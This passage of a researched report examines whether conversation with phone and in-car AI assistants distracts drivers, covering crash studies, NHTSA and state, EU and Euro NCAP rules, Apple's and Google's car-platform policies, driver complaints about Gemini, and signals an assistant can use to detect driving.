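### Do drivers compensate?

Monk and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the gap between experiments and crash data is that drivers adapt. Drivers may slow down, leave more space or stop talking when the road gets difficult. In simulators, drivers on the phone do tend to slow down and leave more space.

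There is less evidence of this on real roads. Fitch and colleagues compared sampled calls with 20 seconds of driving by the same person shortly before the call, and found that drivers generally did not slow down to talk. A following car was within 14 metres in 12.3 percent of the talking samples, against 6.2 percent of the baseline. Perhaps the talkers were failing to keep pace with traffic, or perhaps people make calls in stop-and-go traffic, where cars are closer together. Drivers checked junctions properly about as often with a call (35 percent) as without (38 percent).

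It is harder to tell whether drivers pause the conversation, because the staff who coded the video put talking and listening in one category. The data therefore don't distinguish a driver who went quiet at a roundabout from one who kept talking.

Drivers may also save their calls for easy stretches of road. That would make talking look safer than it is, because calls would be common in calm baseline driving and rare in the conditions that produce crashes. Matching baselines for traffic, weather and speed removes some of this bias. Victor and colleagues used closely matched baselines and still found a large drop in risk, so a preference for quiet roads can't fully explain it. But matching is too coarse to account for a driver who waits ten seconds to finish a merge before making a call.

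### Talking may replace something worse

Victor and colleagues looked for other reasons why drivers who were talking had so few rear-end crashes. Drowsiness was rare in their data, so conversation is unlikely to have helped much by keeping tired drivers awake. The recordings showed only slight evidence that talking kept drivers' eyes on the road ahead, as it does in experiments.

The explanation that fitted best was that talking keeps drivers from doing something more dangerous, rather than protecting them in itself. In many of these crashes, the driver looked away just before the gap to the car ahead began to close, and looked back too late. Most of the crashes involved a glance of less than two seconds. Drivers on a call still looked away from the road ahead, but mostly at mirrors and traffic to the side, and almost never at another task. Those glances were better timed to the traffic than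 glances at a text message or food. An assistant that shows pictures or links on the screen as it speaks would lose some of that advantage.

The researchers warn that the result may not apply to other crashes. Braking for a car looming ahead is close to automatic, but conversation may interfere more with tasks that take thought, such as noticing a red light or planning a turn. Because rear-end crashes are common, a large drop in them could hide an increase in rarer types.

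### What the recordings can miss

Crashes are so rare that even a study of thousands of drivers can fail to detect a modest effect. Suppose talking raised the risk by 10 percent, which the results of Fitch and colleagues don't rule out, and drivers spent 5 percent of their driving time on calls, about the share that Victor and colleagues found in ordinary driving. Talking would then account for about 0.5 percent of crashes. If the same share held for fatal crashes, talking would account for nearly 200 of the 39,254 US road deaths in 2024. This is an illustration, not an estimate, but it shows that an effect too small for these studies to detect could still matter.

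IIHS notes that nobody died in the SHRP 2 crashes and few people were seriously injured, so the study has little data on the crashes people care about most.

Camera footage also doesn't show whether a conversation is easy or upsetting, or whether a silent driver is thinking about the road. Victor and colleagues had only three cases coded as "lost in thought" and excluded them as unreliable. The "only driving" baseline must therefore include some people who were worrying about work or a medical result, which would make talking look less harmful by comparison.

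All of these recordings predate assistants built on large language models. Since hands-free calls don't measurably raise crash risk, Monk and colleagues reason that Gemini Live, which puts a similar load on drivers, should be comparably safe. That is plausible for casual talk, but a conversation with an assistant can differ from a phone call in ways that a measure of attention doesn't capture, such as who keeps the conversation going.

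### Talking to stay awake

The best evidence that talking can reduce risk comes from truck drivers. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI, 2014), which ran several of the studies above, reported an odds ratio of 0.44 for hands-free calls, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.55. This estimate is based on 91 safety-critical events and 901 baselines, far more than the six events behind the figure for built-in systems in cars. Talking on CB radio, the two-way radio that truckers use, had a similar ratio of 0.55. Conversation is most likely to help on long, monotonous drives, although the figures don't prove that alertness explains the lower risk.

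Experiments support that explanation. Fitch and colleagues describe a field study in which regular phone calls made drivers more alert during the call and for up to 20 minutes afterwards. Bond and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which drivers who had been driving for 80 to 90 minutes stayed in their lane better once they started a verbal task.

Researchers from the UK and China tested voice assistants for this purpose, in a study that ETSC's *New study shows in-car voice assistants could help prevent drowsy driving crashes* (2025) summarises. (ETSC is the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group.) During simulated late-night drives, the drivers did one of five things:

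- nothing
- listened passively
- listened for meaning
- repeated phrases after the assistant
- answered its questions

Repeating and answering worked best. Drivers who conversed with the assistant felt less sleepy, showed more physical signs of alertness, stayed in their lane more steadily and paid more attention to the road. Drivers aged 18 to 35 and 36 to 64 both benefited. ETSC doesn't give the number of drivers or the size of the improvements, so it's hard to judge how much difference an assistant would make.

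These results suggest that the usual advice to keep a driver's mental load low may not suit a sleepy driver on an empty road. For that driver, a question that needs an answer may be better than a short statement that needs none. But simulator studies can't show whether conversation prevents crashes on real roads late at night, and an assistant that makes tired drivers feel better may also persuade them to keep driving when they should stop. A sensible design would have the assistant talk with the driver on the way to the next safe place to rest, but not offer conversation as a substitute for resting. None of these studies tested this design.

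### A ChatGPT-based agent in a simulator

Bond and colleagues, at Virginia Tech, tested whether a conversational agent helps drivers who aren't necessarily tired. Forty people drove a moving-base simulator with no agent, with an agent that played scripted lines, and with a ChatGPT-based agent that could hold a continuous conversation. Drivers accelerated and braked more evenly, moved sideways more smoothly and kept a steadier lane position with the ChatGPT-based agent than in the other two conditions. They also preferred it to the scripted agent and rated it more competent and trustworthy.

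The study is encouraging, but the simulator test by Horrey and Wickens showed that people can drive smoothly and still react slowly. Fitch and colleagues found that people on hand-held phones drifted out of their lane less often than when they weren't talking, but that doesn't prove that holding a phone makes a driver safer. To show a safety benefit, an experiment would also have to measure how fast drivers brake when a pedestrian steps out.

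The agent also had an advantage over most assistants on sale, because the ChatGPT app played a prepared, matching response after an unexpected event on the simulated road.

### What a designer can conclude

The evidence doesn't justify banning conversation. None of the video studies found a higher risk for hands-free calls when analyzed on their own. A driver whose assistant refuses to talk may pick up the phone instead, and Owens and colleagues found that texting roughly doubled the odds of a crash.

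Demanding traffic calls for more care. Experiments show that talking slows drivers' reactions, Victor and colleagues suspect that mental load does more harm at junctions than behind another car, and the crash data are too limited to settle the matter. If talking is as safe as the recordings suggest, drivers' own adjustment is probably their main protection in difficult moments. Since drivers on calls mostly don't slow down, much of that adjustment has to come from when they talk and when they stop talking.

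An assistant can easily interfere with this. It can start a conversation as the driver joins a motorway, end every answer with another question, or repeat itself when the driver goes silent. A better rule, again a proposal, is to let an alert driver decide when to start talking and stop easily at any point. The assistant would remember where the conversation stopped and wait, without asking whether the driver is still there. The driver with the blood test could then go quiet for a busy junction and ask what 6.8 means after getting through it.

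## What government rules say about talking to devices while driving

No regulator requires an assistant to let the driver break off a conversation and resume it later. In the United States, NHTSA's guidelines on driver distraction come closest to a set of rules for devices in cars, but they are voluntary and don't cover speech. The binding rules are mostly state laws about holding a phone.

### Three phases, one of them finished

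In 2010, NHTSA announced that it would write its guidelines in three phases.

| Phase | What it covers | Status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looking at and touching devices built into the car | Final since 2013 | None |
| 2 | Looking at and touching phones and devices added later | Proposed in 2016, still a proposal | None, even if NHTSA finishes it |
| 3 | Talking and listening, on any device | Not published | None; NHTSA planned voluntary guidelines here too |

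In 2013, NHTSA gave several reasons for issuing guidelines instead of a binding safety standard: the technology was changing fast, the data were insufficient to estimate what a regulation would achieve, and drivers differ so much that a repeatable pass-or-fail test is hard to design. A carmaker that ignores the guidelines breaks no federal rule, and NHTSA said only that it would monitor which models conform.

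### What Phase 1 limits

Some functions are so distracting, in NHTSA's view, that a car should block them whenever the driver is driving:

- video unrelated to driving
- most photographs and graphics
- text that scrolls by itself
- typing messages or web searches
- text from books, articles, web pages, social media, advertisements or messages

The 2012 draft would have let a screen show up to 30 characters of text unrelated to driving. The final version has no character limit. It bans all text from the sources in the last item and allows other text if it passes a test of how long drivers look at it.

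If the driver with the blood test asks for an explanation on the screen, the guidelines clearly rule out showing a web page about HbA1c. A paragraph that a language model has just composed is harder to classify, because it is neither a web page nor a message, and nobody was writing rules for such text in 2013. The cautious interpretation is to treat it like a web page, since it takes just as long to read. The assistant can read the same paragraph aloud under the guidelines, because NHTSA's definition of reading excludes text that the driver hears.

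Everything that isn't blocked outright has to pass a test. In the main version, 24 people drive a simulator behind a car travelling at 50 mph and do the task once. At least 21 of them must meet each of these limits:

- their glances away from the road average no more than 2 seconds
- no more than 15 percent of those glances last longer than 2 seconds
- the glances add up to no more than 12 seconds

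In the alternative version, drivers wear goggles that alternate between 1.5 seconds open and 1.5 seconds closed, and they have to finish the task within 12 seconds of open time. If a task fails the test, the car should block it during driving.

NHTSA based its 12-second limit on tuning a radio by hand, which it treats as the most distraction a driver should accept. Carmakers based their 20-second limit on the same task, but NHTSA concluded that they had made a statistical error. NHTSA chose to measure glances because it found no other measure with an established link to crashes. That is a good reason, but it means the test doesn't measure mental load.

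NHTSA gives the example of an emergency call, which it splits into dialling 911, talking to the operator and hanging up. Its guidelines cover dialling and hanging up, but not the conversation with the operator. Similarly, they cover the two taps that start a conversation with Gemini Live and the tap that stops it, but not the conversation itself.

### The 12-second limit applied to a conversation

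Suppose someone applied the 12-second limit to speech anyway. The driver talks about the blood test for three minutes and glances at the screen from time to time. In the longer Gemini Live conversations, drivers looked at the screen for about 8 percent of the time, in glances averaging 0.63 seconds. At that rate:

- total looking time is 180 × 0.08 = 14.4 seconds
- the number of glances is 14.4 / 0.63, or about 23

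The average glance away from the road is well under 2 seconds, but the glances total more than 12 seconds, so the conversation fails. It would have passed if it had ended after two and a half minutes, when the total was exactly 12 seconds. But the driver looked at the road just as much in the last half minute as in the first.

The 12-second limit makes more sense for the tasks it was designed for than for conversation. People who tapped circles on a tablet in the Washington and Toyota experiment had their eyes off the road 57 percent of the time. At that rate, a driver reaches 12 seconds of looking away after about 21 seconds of tapping. Entering an address also makes a driver look away for much of a short period, so the total is a fair measure of how long the task lasts. In a conversation, the same 12 seconds can be spread over several minutes.

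Testers would also have to decide what counts as one task. NHTSA defines a testable task as a planned sequence of steps from a fixed start to a fixed end, towards a goal that drivers will normally pursue until they reach it. A conversation has no fixed end. A tester could treat each question and answer as its own task, but then almost any conversation would pass. In the Gemini Live test, an exchange took about 35 seconds on average, and drivers looked away from the road for about 5.6 seconds. Six such exchanges would take three and a half minutes, with about 34 seconds of looking away. Each exchange would pass by itself, although 34 seconds is more than twice the time spent looking away in the three-minute conversation that failed.

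The limit measures how many seconds a driver spends looking at a screen, so an assistant could deliver an hour of terrible news with the screen off and still comply.

NHTSA had already faced a similar problem with video. A film can go on indefinitely, so there is no task to time, which was one of the agency's reasons for blocking video altogether. Conversations are also open-ended, but the crash data give no comparable reason to block them. Speech needs to be assessed differently, probably with one measure of where drivers look and another of their attention. In 2013, NHTSA thought that combining a detection response task with eye tracking was likely to work.

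### Why there are no voice guidelines

Several organisations urged NHTSA not to leave voice until last. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major crashes, pointed to a 2004 bus crash in Alexandria, Virginia, in which the driver had been using a hands-free phone. Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, predicted that carmakers would convert the text messages and social media that Phase 1 blocked into a continuous stream of audio. General Motors also wanted voice included, but because it saw speech as a way to cut the time drivers spend looking at screens.

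NHTSA largely shared the worry about voice systems but said it didn't yet know what to recommend. It had no agreed test for them and no pass mark. It also hadn't decided whether to test how accurately a system recognises speech, or whether to give advice on menus. It expected mental distraction to vary enormously, from little or none in a casual chat to a lot in a serious debate.

The research is still going on thirteen years later, and NHTSA's *Modern Voice Command Interfaces* (2026) sought permission for another study. Some of the 2013 questions are now out of date, since advice on menus is little use for an assistant that has none. Nobody in 2013 was asking how long a machine should talk.

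Even so, two of the principles behind Phase 1 apply well to speech. A driver should be able to interrupt any task and resume it at the same point or another sensible one, and the driver, not the device, should control the pace.

The second principle is harder for a voice to meet than for a screen, because a spoken answer keeps going while the driver checks a mirror, whereas a page of text waits until the driver looks at it. NHTSA recommends blocking text that scrolls at a pace the driver doesn't control, and a long spoken answer is close to an audio version of that. An assistant could satisfy the principle by stopping at natural points and continuing only when the driver wants more. This extends the guidelines by analogy, since NHTSA has never applied them to speech. The only recommendation directly about sound is that a device shouldn't drown out warnings and the driver should be able to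 mute it.

### Phones and drive mode

Phase 1 covers only systems the carmaker builds in, so a driver who dislikes the restrictions can use a phone instead. Toyota and the main US carmakers' association raised this in their comments on the draft. NHTSA replied that built-in systems were becoming good enough at hands-free messaging that drivers would have little reason to go back to their phones.

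Under the phone guidelines that NHTSA (2016) proposed, drivers would pair their phone with the car and operate it through the car's own screen and controls, which would apply the Phase 1 limits. An unpaired phone would switch to a drive mode that blocks the same functions and has a simpler interface for the rest.

Ideally, drive mode would start automatically when the phone detected that its user was driving. But a phone in a moving car may belong to a passenger, and NHTSA judged that the technology for telling drivers from passengers still needed work. Until it was ready, users could turn drive mode on manually. This is a weak safeguard for drivers who most want to use their phones. An assistant also can't assume that its user isn't driving just because drive mode is off.

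NHTSA is now planning to test how well drive modes work. Its plan has two experiments in the Phoenix area, with 36 final participants in each, aged 18 to 60:

- On a test track, people do tasks on a phone in a parked car while wearing goggles that block their view at intervals, and then do tasks while driving round the track.
- On a course marked out with cones, they do the tasks while steering through it.

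Cameras and an eye tracker will record people's gaze, pupil size and blinking. NHTSA wants to know how drive modes differ from one another and from the normal phone interface, what makes people accept them, and how well they follow the guidelines. The notice doesn't list the phone tasks, so it isn't clear whether any involve talking to an assistant.

NHTSA's study of drive modes needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before it can collect data. NHTSA published its first notice in February 2026 and received two comments. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Studies How Drive Modes Affect Driver Focus* (2026), a second notice followed on 8 June, with comments open until 8 July. The study was still awaiting approval in the summer, so any best practices based on it are some way off.

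In one of the comments, Consumer Reports (2026) revives the carmakers' objection from 2013. The objection is that a restricted interface may look safer in an experiment where people use it as intended, but safety on the road depends on what drivers do when it stops them from sending a message. Some will give up or wait, which is the point of the restriction, while others will turn drive mode off and finish the task on the ordinary screen. Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to find out which restrictions lead to which response, and whether some lead to more long glances away from the road.

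When an assistant declines a driver's request, it imposes the same kind of restriction, so a test of that assistant should also count the drivers who use their phones instead.

### What hands-free laws forbid

Unlike the guidelines, state laws bind the driver. *Distracted Driving*, a chart from the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), lists 34 states that ban all drivers from using a hand-held phone. Islands' *Just Touching Your Phone At A Red Light*, which also cites GHSA, gives 33. No state bans all phone use for all drivers, but 36 states and Washington, D.C. ban it for novice drivers.

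Section 23123.5 of California's Vehicle Code forbids driving while holding and operating a phone. A driver may use a phone hands-free by voice, and may touch it only if it is mounted and the action takes a single swipe or tap. An assistant that needs two taps to start, as Gemini Live did in the Maryland test, would probably break that rule even on a mounted phone. The section exempts systems that the manufacturer built into the car.

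Section 23124 bans drivers under 18 from using a phone, even with a hands-free device, except in an emergency. A 17-year-old in California who asks a phone assistant about a blood test while driving is breaking the law, however short the answer is. Banning the whole conversation is probably the closest any of these laws comes to regulating it.

Georgia's hands-free law forbids drivers to hold a phone or support it with any part of the body. It also bans writing, sending or reading text messages, but allows drivers to dictate a message that the phone converts to text. Yet composing a message this way took more attention than a phone call in the Utah group's experiments.

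In Great Britain, regulation 110 of the Road Vehicles (Construction and Use) Regulations 1986 bans using a hand-held phone while driving. Since an amendment in 2022, "using" has included lighting up the screen, unlocking the phone, opening an app and sending or receiving spoken content. A driver who picks up the phone to ask its assistant a question therefore commits an offence, even while waiting at a red light. Asking the same question by voice is legal if the phone is in a cradle. Narrow exceptions include emergency calls when stopping would be unsafe or impractical.

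In Britain, the Highway Code warns that hands-free equipment is also likely to distract drivers. If their driving suffers, the police can still charge them with careless driving or with not being in proper control, even if they were using the device hands-free.

All these laws distinguish mainly between hand-held and hands-free use. This fits the crash data, which give much stronger evidence against handling a phone than against talking on one. The distinction is also easier to enforce, because police can see a phone in a driver's hand. But it makes little sense as a way to limit mental load, since a hands-free call takes about as much attention as a hand-held one.

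### European rules on warnings and buttons

The European Union's General Safety Regulation (2019/2144) has required a distraction warning system in new models since July 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The system tracks the driver's gaze and, under the detailed rules, must warn a driver who looks down towards the lap or lower dashboard for about 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or about 6 seconds at lower speeds.

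Conversation would rarely trigger this. The glances in the Gemini Live test were far shorter, and a driver absorbed in a possible diagnosis may stare straight ahead.

The same regulation has a privacy rule that matters more for assistants than the warning does. The system may not keep data longer than it needs to, and the data may never go to third parties. So if an outside company wants its assistant to go quiet when the driver seems distracted, it can't simply ask the carmaker for the EU-required camera's output.

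Euro NCAP rates the safety of new cars. It isn't a regulator, but carmakers compete for its stars. Since January 2026, its ratings have rewarded separate physical controls for the indicators, hazard lights, horn, wipers and emergency call. A carmaker loses points if the wipers can only be controlled by touchscreen or voice assistant. This keeps a few urgent functions away from the assistant, which is sensible because a driver caught in a sudden downpour shouldn't have to rely on speech recognition to turn on the wipers.

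Euro NCAP also scores systems that monitor the driver. The protocol it introduced in 2023 counts repeated short glances as distraction when they add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period. This suits conversation far better than a fixed total for each task. The driver in the three-minute example looks at the screen for about 2.4 seconds in every 30, which is well below the threshold however long the conversation lasts. A driver searching through a menu reaches it quickly. Anyone testing an assistant could use this measure for visual distraction.

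### Whether any rule covers the words

These rules cover where drivers look, what they hold, how loud a device is and which controls have buttons, but not what an assistant says. If an adult driver asked the blood-test question by voice and never touched the phone, an assistant could answer with a ten-minute lecture on diabetes, or with a single sentence and an offer to continue after parking. Both answers would be legal in California, Georgia and Great Britain, and neither would conflict with NHTSA's guidelines or the EU's rules on distraction warnings.

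The responsibility falls mainly on the driver. NHTSA wrote in its phone proposal that driving safely and obeying state law remain the driver's job, whatever device makers do. But the driver can't know in advance how long or upsetting an answer will be, and the assistant's developer can influence both. For now, the only written limits on either are in companies' own policies and in Apple's and Google's requirements for apps in cars.

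## What car platforms and current assistants allow on the move

Apple and Google have detailed rules for what an app may show a driver, but almost none for what an assistant may say. The companies that make the assistants have published little about it either.

### Apple's rules for chatbots in CarPlay

For years, Siri was the only general assistant that drivers could use in CarPlay. In February 2026, Apple added chatbots to its list of permitted app types, next to navigation, audio, parking and fast-food ordering, as 9to5Mac's *iOS 26.4 adds a new category of CarPlay apps* (2026) reported. Apple calls them "voice-based conversational apps", and they need iOS 26.4 or later on the iPhone. iDrop News' *iOS 26.4 Opens CarPlay to ChatGPT and Gemini* quotes three rules for them from Apple's developer guide. In short:

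1. The app must work mainly by voice from the moment it opens, respond to questions or requests, and perform actions.
2. It may keep an audio session open, which gives it use of the car's sound system, only while someone is actively using its voice features.
3. It must suit the driving environment, for example by not answering with text or pictures on the screen.

App makers also can't design their own screens and have to use Apple's templates, ready-made layouts such as lists, grids and alerts. A chatbot can go no more than three screens deep, counting the first, according to AppleInsider. It can show nearby places, such as cafés, in a list with a small map. It has no wake word, so the driver has to open the app, and it can't control the car or the iPhone's functions, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Brings CarPlay Support for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026).

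During a conversation, the CarPlay screen can show a short prompt, an animated icon and up to two buttons, for example to start navigation or make a call. Apple's *Rev up your CarPlay app* (2026), a session for developers, also recommends playing a sound while the app prepares its answer. This is good advice, because people in simulator tests by Jenness and colleagues looked away from the road more when a voice system was slow to respond.

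The same session covers video, which CarPlay shows only in supported cars while they are parked. If the car signals that video isn't available, CarPlay plays only the audio. Apple treats chatbots in much the same way, blocking visuals but allowing audio.

### What Apple leaves to the app maker

Apple's three rules prohibit putting the text on the car's screen but allow the other six possible responses to the blood-test question. Apple supplies a button for one of them, calling the doctor's office, and leaves the other five, from a full explanation to a refusal, up to the app maker.

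Apple reviews every chatbot before allowing it into CarPlay, and could set more requirements at that stage. In *Entitlement review and monetization*, an exchange on Apple's developer site, a developer asked whether the company has specific safety expectations for conversational apps. An Apple employee replied that an app should offer features that are "meaningful to use while driving" and shouldn't require people to handle their iPhone or tell them to pick it up. An assistant that postpones explaining a blood test should therefore say that the explanation will be available after the drive, not that the driver can find it on the phone now. The employee didn't define "meaningful" or mention the length or subject of a conversation.

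The quoted rules require an app to answer questions as well as perform actions, and they don't limit the kind of question. AppleInsider interprets them more strictly, as a sign that Apple wants assistants that carry out tasks, not open-ended conversation, and doesn't welcome long or unexpected answers. But Apple has since approved several apps built for open-ended talk.

Apple used to be stricter about speech in CarPlay. Its *CarPlay App Programming Guide* (2022) barred audio apps from reading web pages or emails aloud and kept email out of communication apps. "Driving task" apps had to help with the drive itself, and nearly all voice interaction had to go through Apple's Siri. Today Microsoft offers its chatbot Copilot in CarPlay for catching up on emails, preparing for meetings and brainstorming. Consumers Union predicted something close to this in 2013, when it warned that blocked text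 would come back as audio.

The audio-session rule comes closest to governing the conversation itself, but its purpose is to avoid interrupting the car's radio. Apple's 2022 guide explains that opening an audio session immediately cuts off FM radio, so an app shouldn't hold one needlessly. The rule could make it harder for a driver to break off and resume a conversation. If the driver goes quiet at a busy junction, it is unclear whether an app that waits silently counts as "actively" in use. If the app closes the session, the driver may have to touch the screen to continue. A reasonable compromise, apparently untested, would be to keep the session open through a short silence, then close it and save the conversation.

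### Google's rules for Android Auto

Google allows its own Gemini on Android Auto but not other companies' chatbots, so it has no matching set of rules for them. According to Android Authority, Google's list of permitted app types leaves them out, so drivers can't use them through Android Auto even when parked, when they can watch videos and play games. The only workarounds go through the phone, such as making ChatGPT its default assistant.

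The rules for other apps show what Google considers too distracting. Google's *Car app quality* applies these limits, among others, to most apps that people use while driving:

- no animation and no text that scrolls by itself
- no images, with exceptions such as album art, lane guidance and pictures that help with a driving decision
- no displayed advertising text beyond the name of the advertiser or product
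- no notifications unless they are relevant to the driver's needs
- no more than five screens to complete a task

Google's staff test each app by hand before approving it. These requirements would all work for an app that lists petrol stations, but almost none of them apply to an assistant explaining diabetes aloud.

Email shows how differently Google treats screens and speech. The same rules forbid messaging apps built for long messages and name email as an example. Keverenge (2026) writes in *Gemini on Android Auto can now summarize long emails, star messages* that drivers had no official way to reach their Gmail inbox through Android Auto before Gemini arrived in late 2025. Since 1 December 2026, Gemini has been able to summarise long emails aloud, star important ones and move calendar events based on their contents.

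A spoken summary of an email is probably better than reading the email on a screen, and it takes less time than hearing the whole message. But if a medical lab has emailed a test result, the driver still learns it while driving at 100 km/h. Google's ban on email apps doesn't prevent this, because it covers apps that other companies submit, not Gemini's responses.

Google also publishes *Preloaded assistants UX guidelines* for assistants that carmakers install in vehicles running Android Automotive, its operating system for cars. The guidelines tell developers to let drivers do most things by voice, keep tasks simple and allow setup only when the car is parked. Their advice on errors calls for short instructions and concise wording, but they set no length limit for ordinary answers. They link to requirements for Android 10, which came out in 2019, so they were probably not written with today's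 talkative assistants in mind.

### What the assistants do differently in a car

Hall reported in *CarPlay now works with five major chatbot apps* that ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Meta AI and Claude had CarPlay apps by early September 2026. Copilot has one too. Gemini still had none at that point, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude on CarPlay*.

The table shows what four assistants leave out in the car and what is known about changes to their answers. It draws on the makers' help pages and, for Claude, on Notebookcheck.

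| Assistant | What the car version leaves out | Documented change in what it says |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in CarPlay | maps, live location, vehicle information, control of the car or other apps | None. OpenAI describes conversations as similar to those in its iPhone app |
| Copilot in CarPlay | some features of the phone app, which Microsoft doesn't list | A "low-distraction experience", with no details |
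| Claude in CarPlay | everything except voice conversation and a few simple controls | None. Anthropic had published nothing about the app by 8 September 2026 |
| Gemini in Android Auto | no list of features it leaves out | None |

None of these companies' pages mentions shorter answers, postponed topics, extra refusals or different advertising for drivers. The companies may have made such changes without announcing them, but anyone relying on the published information has to assume that a driver gets the same answer as someone at home.

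ChatGPT can't get the car's speed or location, so OpenAI would have to rely on another signal, such as the app running in CarPlay, to adapt its answers. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT in CarPlay* doesn't state whether the model receives that signal. The page advises drivers to use the device only when the law and conditions allow, to set it up before driving, and to "avoid interacting with your device while the vehicle is in motion". It also explains how to start a voice chat while driving, so "interacting" presumably means touching. Microsoft gives almost the same advice for Copilot.

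The number of taps needed to start talking also differs. A driver normally selects ChatGPT on the car's screen and then a new voice chat, but a setting on the phone removes the second tap by making the app go straight to voice. CarPlay also reopens the last app the driver used, so with that setting on, ChatGPT might start listening as soon as the phone connects. The driver then doesn't have to look at the screen, but doesn't choose when to start talking either. Copilot users can ask Siri to start it instead of using the screen, which partly makes up for the lack of a wake word.

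Claude's car screen is minimal. During a conversation, it shows whether Claude is listening or speaking, with one button to mute the microphone and another to end the conversation. Anthropic added the car interface without announcing it, and Notebookcheck found nothing when it searched the company's help centre for "CarPlay".

Siri has advantages in CarPlay that Apple doesn't give to competing assistants. It responds to a wake word and to a button in the car that drivers can't assign to another assistant. Apple planned to bring a reworked, more conversational Siri to CarPlay with iOS 27 in September 2026. Apple doesn't mention any limit on how long Siri or another assistant may talk in its developer session on iOS 27.

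### Google's suggestions for what to talk about

Google encourages drivers to have demanding conversations with Gemini. *Chat with Gemini in your car* suggests using Gemini Live to discuss "music artists or quantum theory", or to play trivia. Elsewhere, Google recommends rehearsing for an important meeting or having Gemini simplify a complex topic. Rehearsing a request for a pay rise, for example, is probably more demanding than the casual chat in the Maryland road test. Yet Google tells business partners in *Gemini makes the drive even smarter* that Gemini helps drivers while "minimizing distractions".

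On the help page, Google also warns drivers not to rely on Gemini for critical information or safety-related matters while driving, because Gemini can present false information as fact. Google doesn't say that Gemini will decline to discuss a possible diabetes diagnosis, which most people would consider critical information, or that it will repeat the warning aloud when a driver asks about one. Google says that in cars with Google built in, filters limit inappropriate content but aren't perfect and may let through answers unsuitable for children in the car. These filters are the only content control that either page describes, and they are unrelated to how busy the driver is.

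In October 2026, Google brought Personal Intelligence, which tailors Gemini's help to the user, to Android Auto and cars with Google built in (Diaz, 2026, *Gemini's Personal Intelligence buckles up for Android Auto drivers*). A simple question is more likely to lead to something upsetting or complicated when the assistant knows more about its user's life.

### Assistants that come with the car

The carmaker and its suppliers decide how a built-in assistant behaves, because it isn't an app on CarPlay or Android Auto. Examples include BMW's work with Amazon's Alexa+, Mercedes-Benz's own assistant, and Grok in Teslas. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was in Teslas before it came to CarPlay in May 2026, according to iClarified's *Grok Voice Mode Now Available on Apple CarPlay* (2026).

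In CarPlay, someone has to open the app to start Grok, while in a Tesla it responds to anyone in the car who uses its wake phrase, according to Gadget Hacks. A child in the back seat could therefore start a conversation that draws in the driver. A passenger talking to the driver can see a lorry pulling out and stop, but Grok would need a way to detect the lorry and a rule for how to respond.

### What drivers complain about

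The complaints about Gemini on Android Auto come mostly from forums and reader comments, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. 9to5Google's *Gemini on Android Auto* found early reactions mixed. One driver called it a "total game-changer", and many were glad to replace the old Google Assistant, which often failed to understand them. The most relevant complaint for a driving policy is that Gemini talks too much.

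Android Authority's *Android Auto users say Gemini won't stop talking* describes a driver who asked for music and got a lecture. The driver couldn't interrupt it, and repeating the request afterwards didn't start the music. Others reported unrelated information, persistent follow-up questions and answers so long that they forgot what they had asked. At the time, Gemini had no setting for shorter answers, so drivers could only ask it to be more concise, and it might not remember the request.

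Gemini also tends to keep talking after the driver has finished. If a driver asks for a place and then taps the result, Gemini may keep describing it and ask what else they want. With Google Assistant, touching the screen ended the voice command. A later 9to5Google article complained that Google still hadn't properly fixed the problem in Gemini months after the launch. The fault is small, but it makes the driver listen to speech they no longer need.

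Wrong answers cause a different kind of distraction, because the driver has to notice and correct them. A 9to5Google reader with a 49-minute drive asked Gemini to send his wife an arrival time. Gemini drafted a message that gave 7 minutes, then changed it to 15, and then to 12. Another driver asked for directions to a coffee shop and was told they were somewhere in the Atlantic Ocean. Checking a message three times takes more attention than dictating it once, and a driver who isn't listening closely may approve a message with the wrong time.

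A reviewer for Android Authority found that when Google Maps speaks a direction, it ends a Gemini Live conversation instead of pausing it. The driver then has the extra work of restarting Live and trying to get it back to the subject. Going quiet before a turn is sensible, but NHTSA's principle that interrupted tasks should be easy to resume would suit this case well. The same reviewer wanted Gemini Live to fill its blank space on the screen with photos and forecasts, but leaving it blank is better for the driver's attention.

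Complaints continued into September 2026, when Hawkins (2026) wrote in *Android Auto's Gemini Switch Leaves Drivers Frustrated* that Gemini is good at complicated questions but doesn't always handle drivers' short requests as well. The platform rules don't prevent this, since Apple's and Google's published limits allow a long answer to a request for music.

A 9to5Google reviewer had the opposite impression, because ordinary Gemini (not Gemini Live) seemed to limit its responses in the car, whether the car was moving or parked. The reviewer wondered whether Gemini had detected that they were driving and was cutting the conversation short for safety, or whether it simply worked that way. The answer isn't in Google's help pages.

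## How an assistant can tell that its user is driving

An assistant needs driving context to adapt its answers to drivers. Driving context is any information it receives or can infer about whether its user is driving and how demanding the driving is. The car, phone or app has to detect the drive and report it to the language model.

### Six signals

The table lists the possible signals, roughly from strongest to weakest.

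| Signal | What it shows | When it misleads | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-platform session | The assistant is running in a car | The car is parked, or a passenger is talking | Low: no location or images |
| Gear and speed from the car | The car is parked, stopped or moving | A passenger is talking | Low, unless someone stores the speeds |
| The phone's motion and location | The phone is travelling at road speed | The user is a passenger or on a bus or train | High if the location leaves the phone |
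| Driver-monitoring camera | Where the driver is looking | The driver watches the road but thinks about something else | Very high: video of a face |
| Road noise | The microphone is probably near traffic | The user is in a taxi or on a pavement | High: the sound includes other people's voices |
| The user's words | Whatever the user mentions | The user is planning a trip, joking or lying | Low: the user has already said it |

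An app can get the first signal easily. Android's *Connection API* lets it check whether it is running on Android Auto, Android Automotive or neither. A chatbot in CarPlay has to build its car screen from Apple's templates, so it can presumably also tell when it is in a car.

Gear and speed are more precise, because they separate a parked car from a moving one. Android's *Car User Experience Restrictions* describes how Android Automotive combines them into three states: parked (in Park), idling (out of Park, at zero speed) and moving. But only system software and specially privileged apps can read the state directly, according to Android's *Consume car driving state and UX restrictions*. An assistant that the carmaker installs can have this access, but a chatbot that the driver downloads probably can't.

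Manual cars have no Park position, so NHTSA counts their drivers as driving unless the car is in neutral, the parking brake is on, and the speed is below 5 mph. The agency didn't want to rely on a minimum speed alone, because drivers might then start distracting tasks at junctions and in slow traffic.

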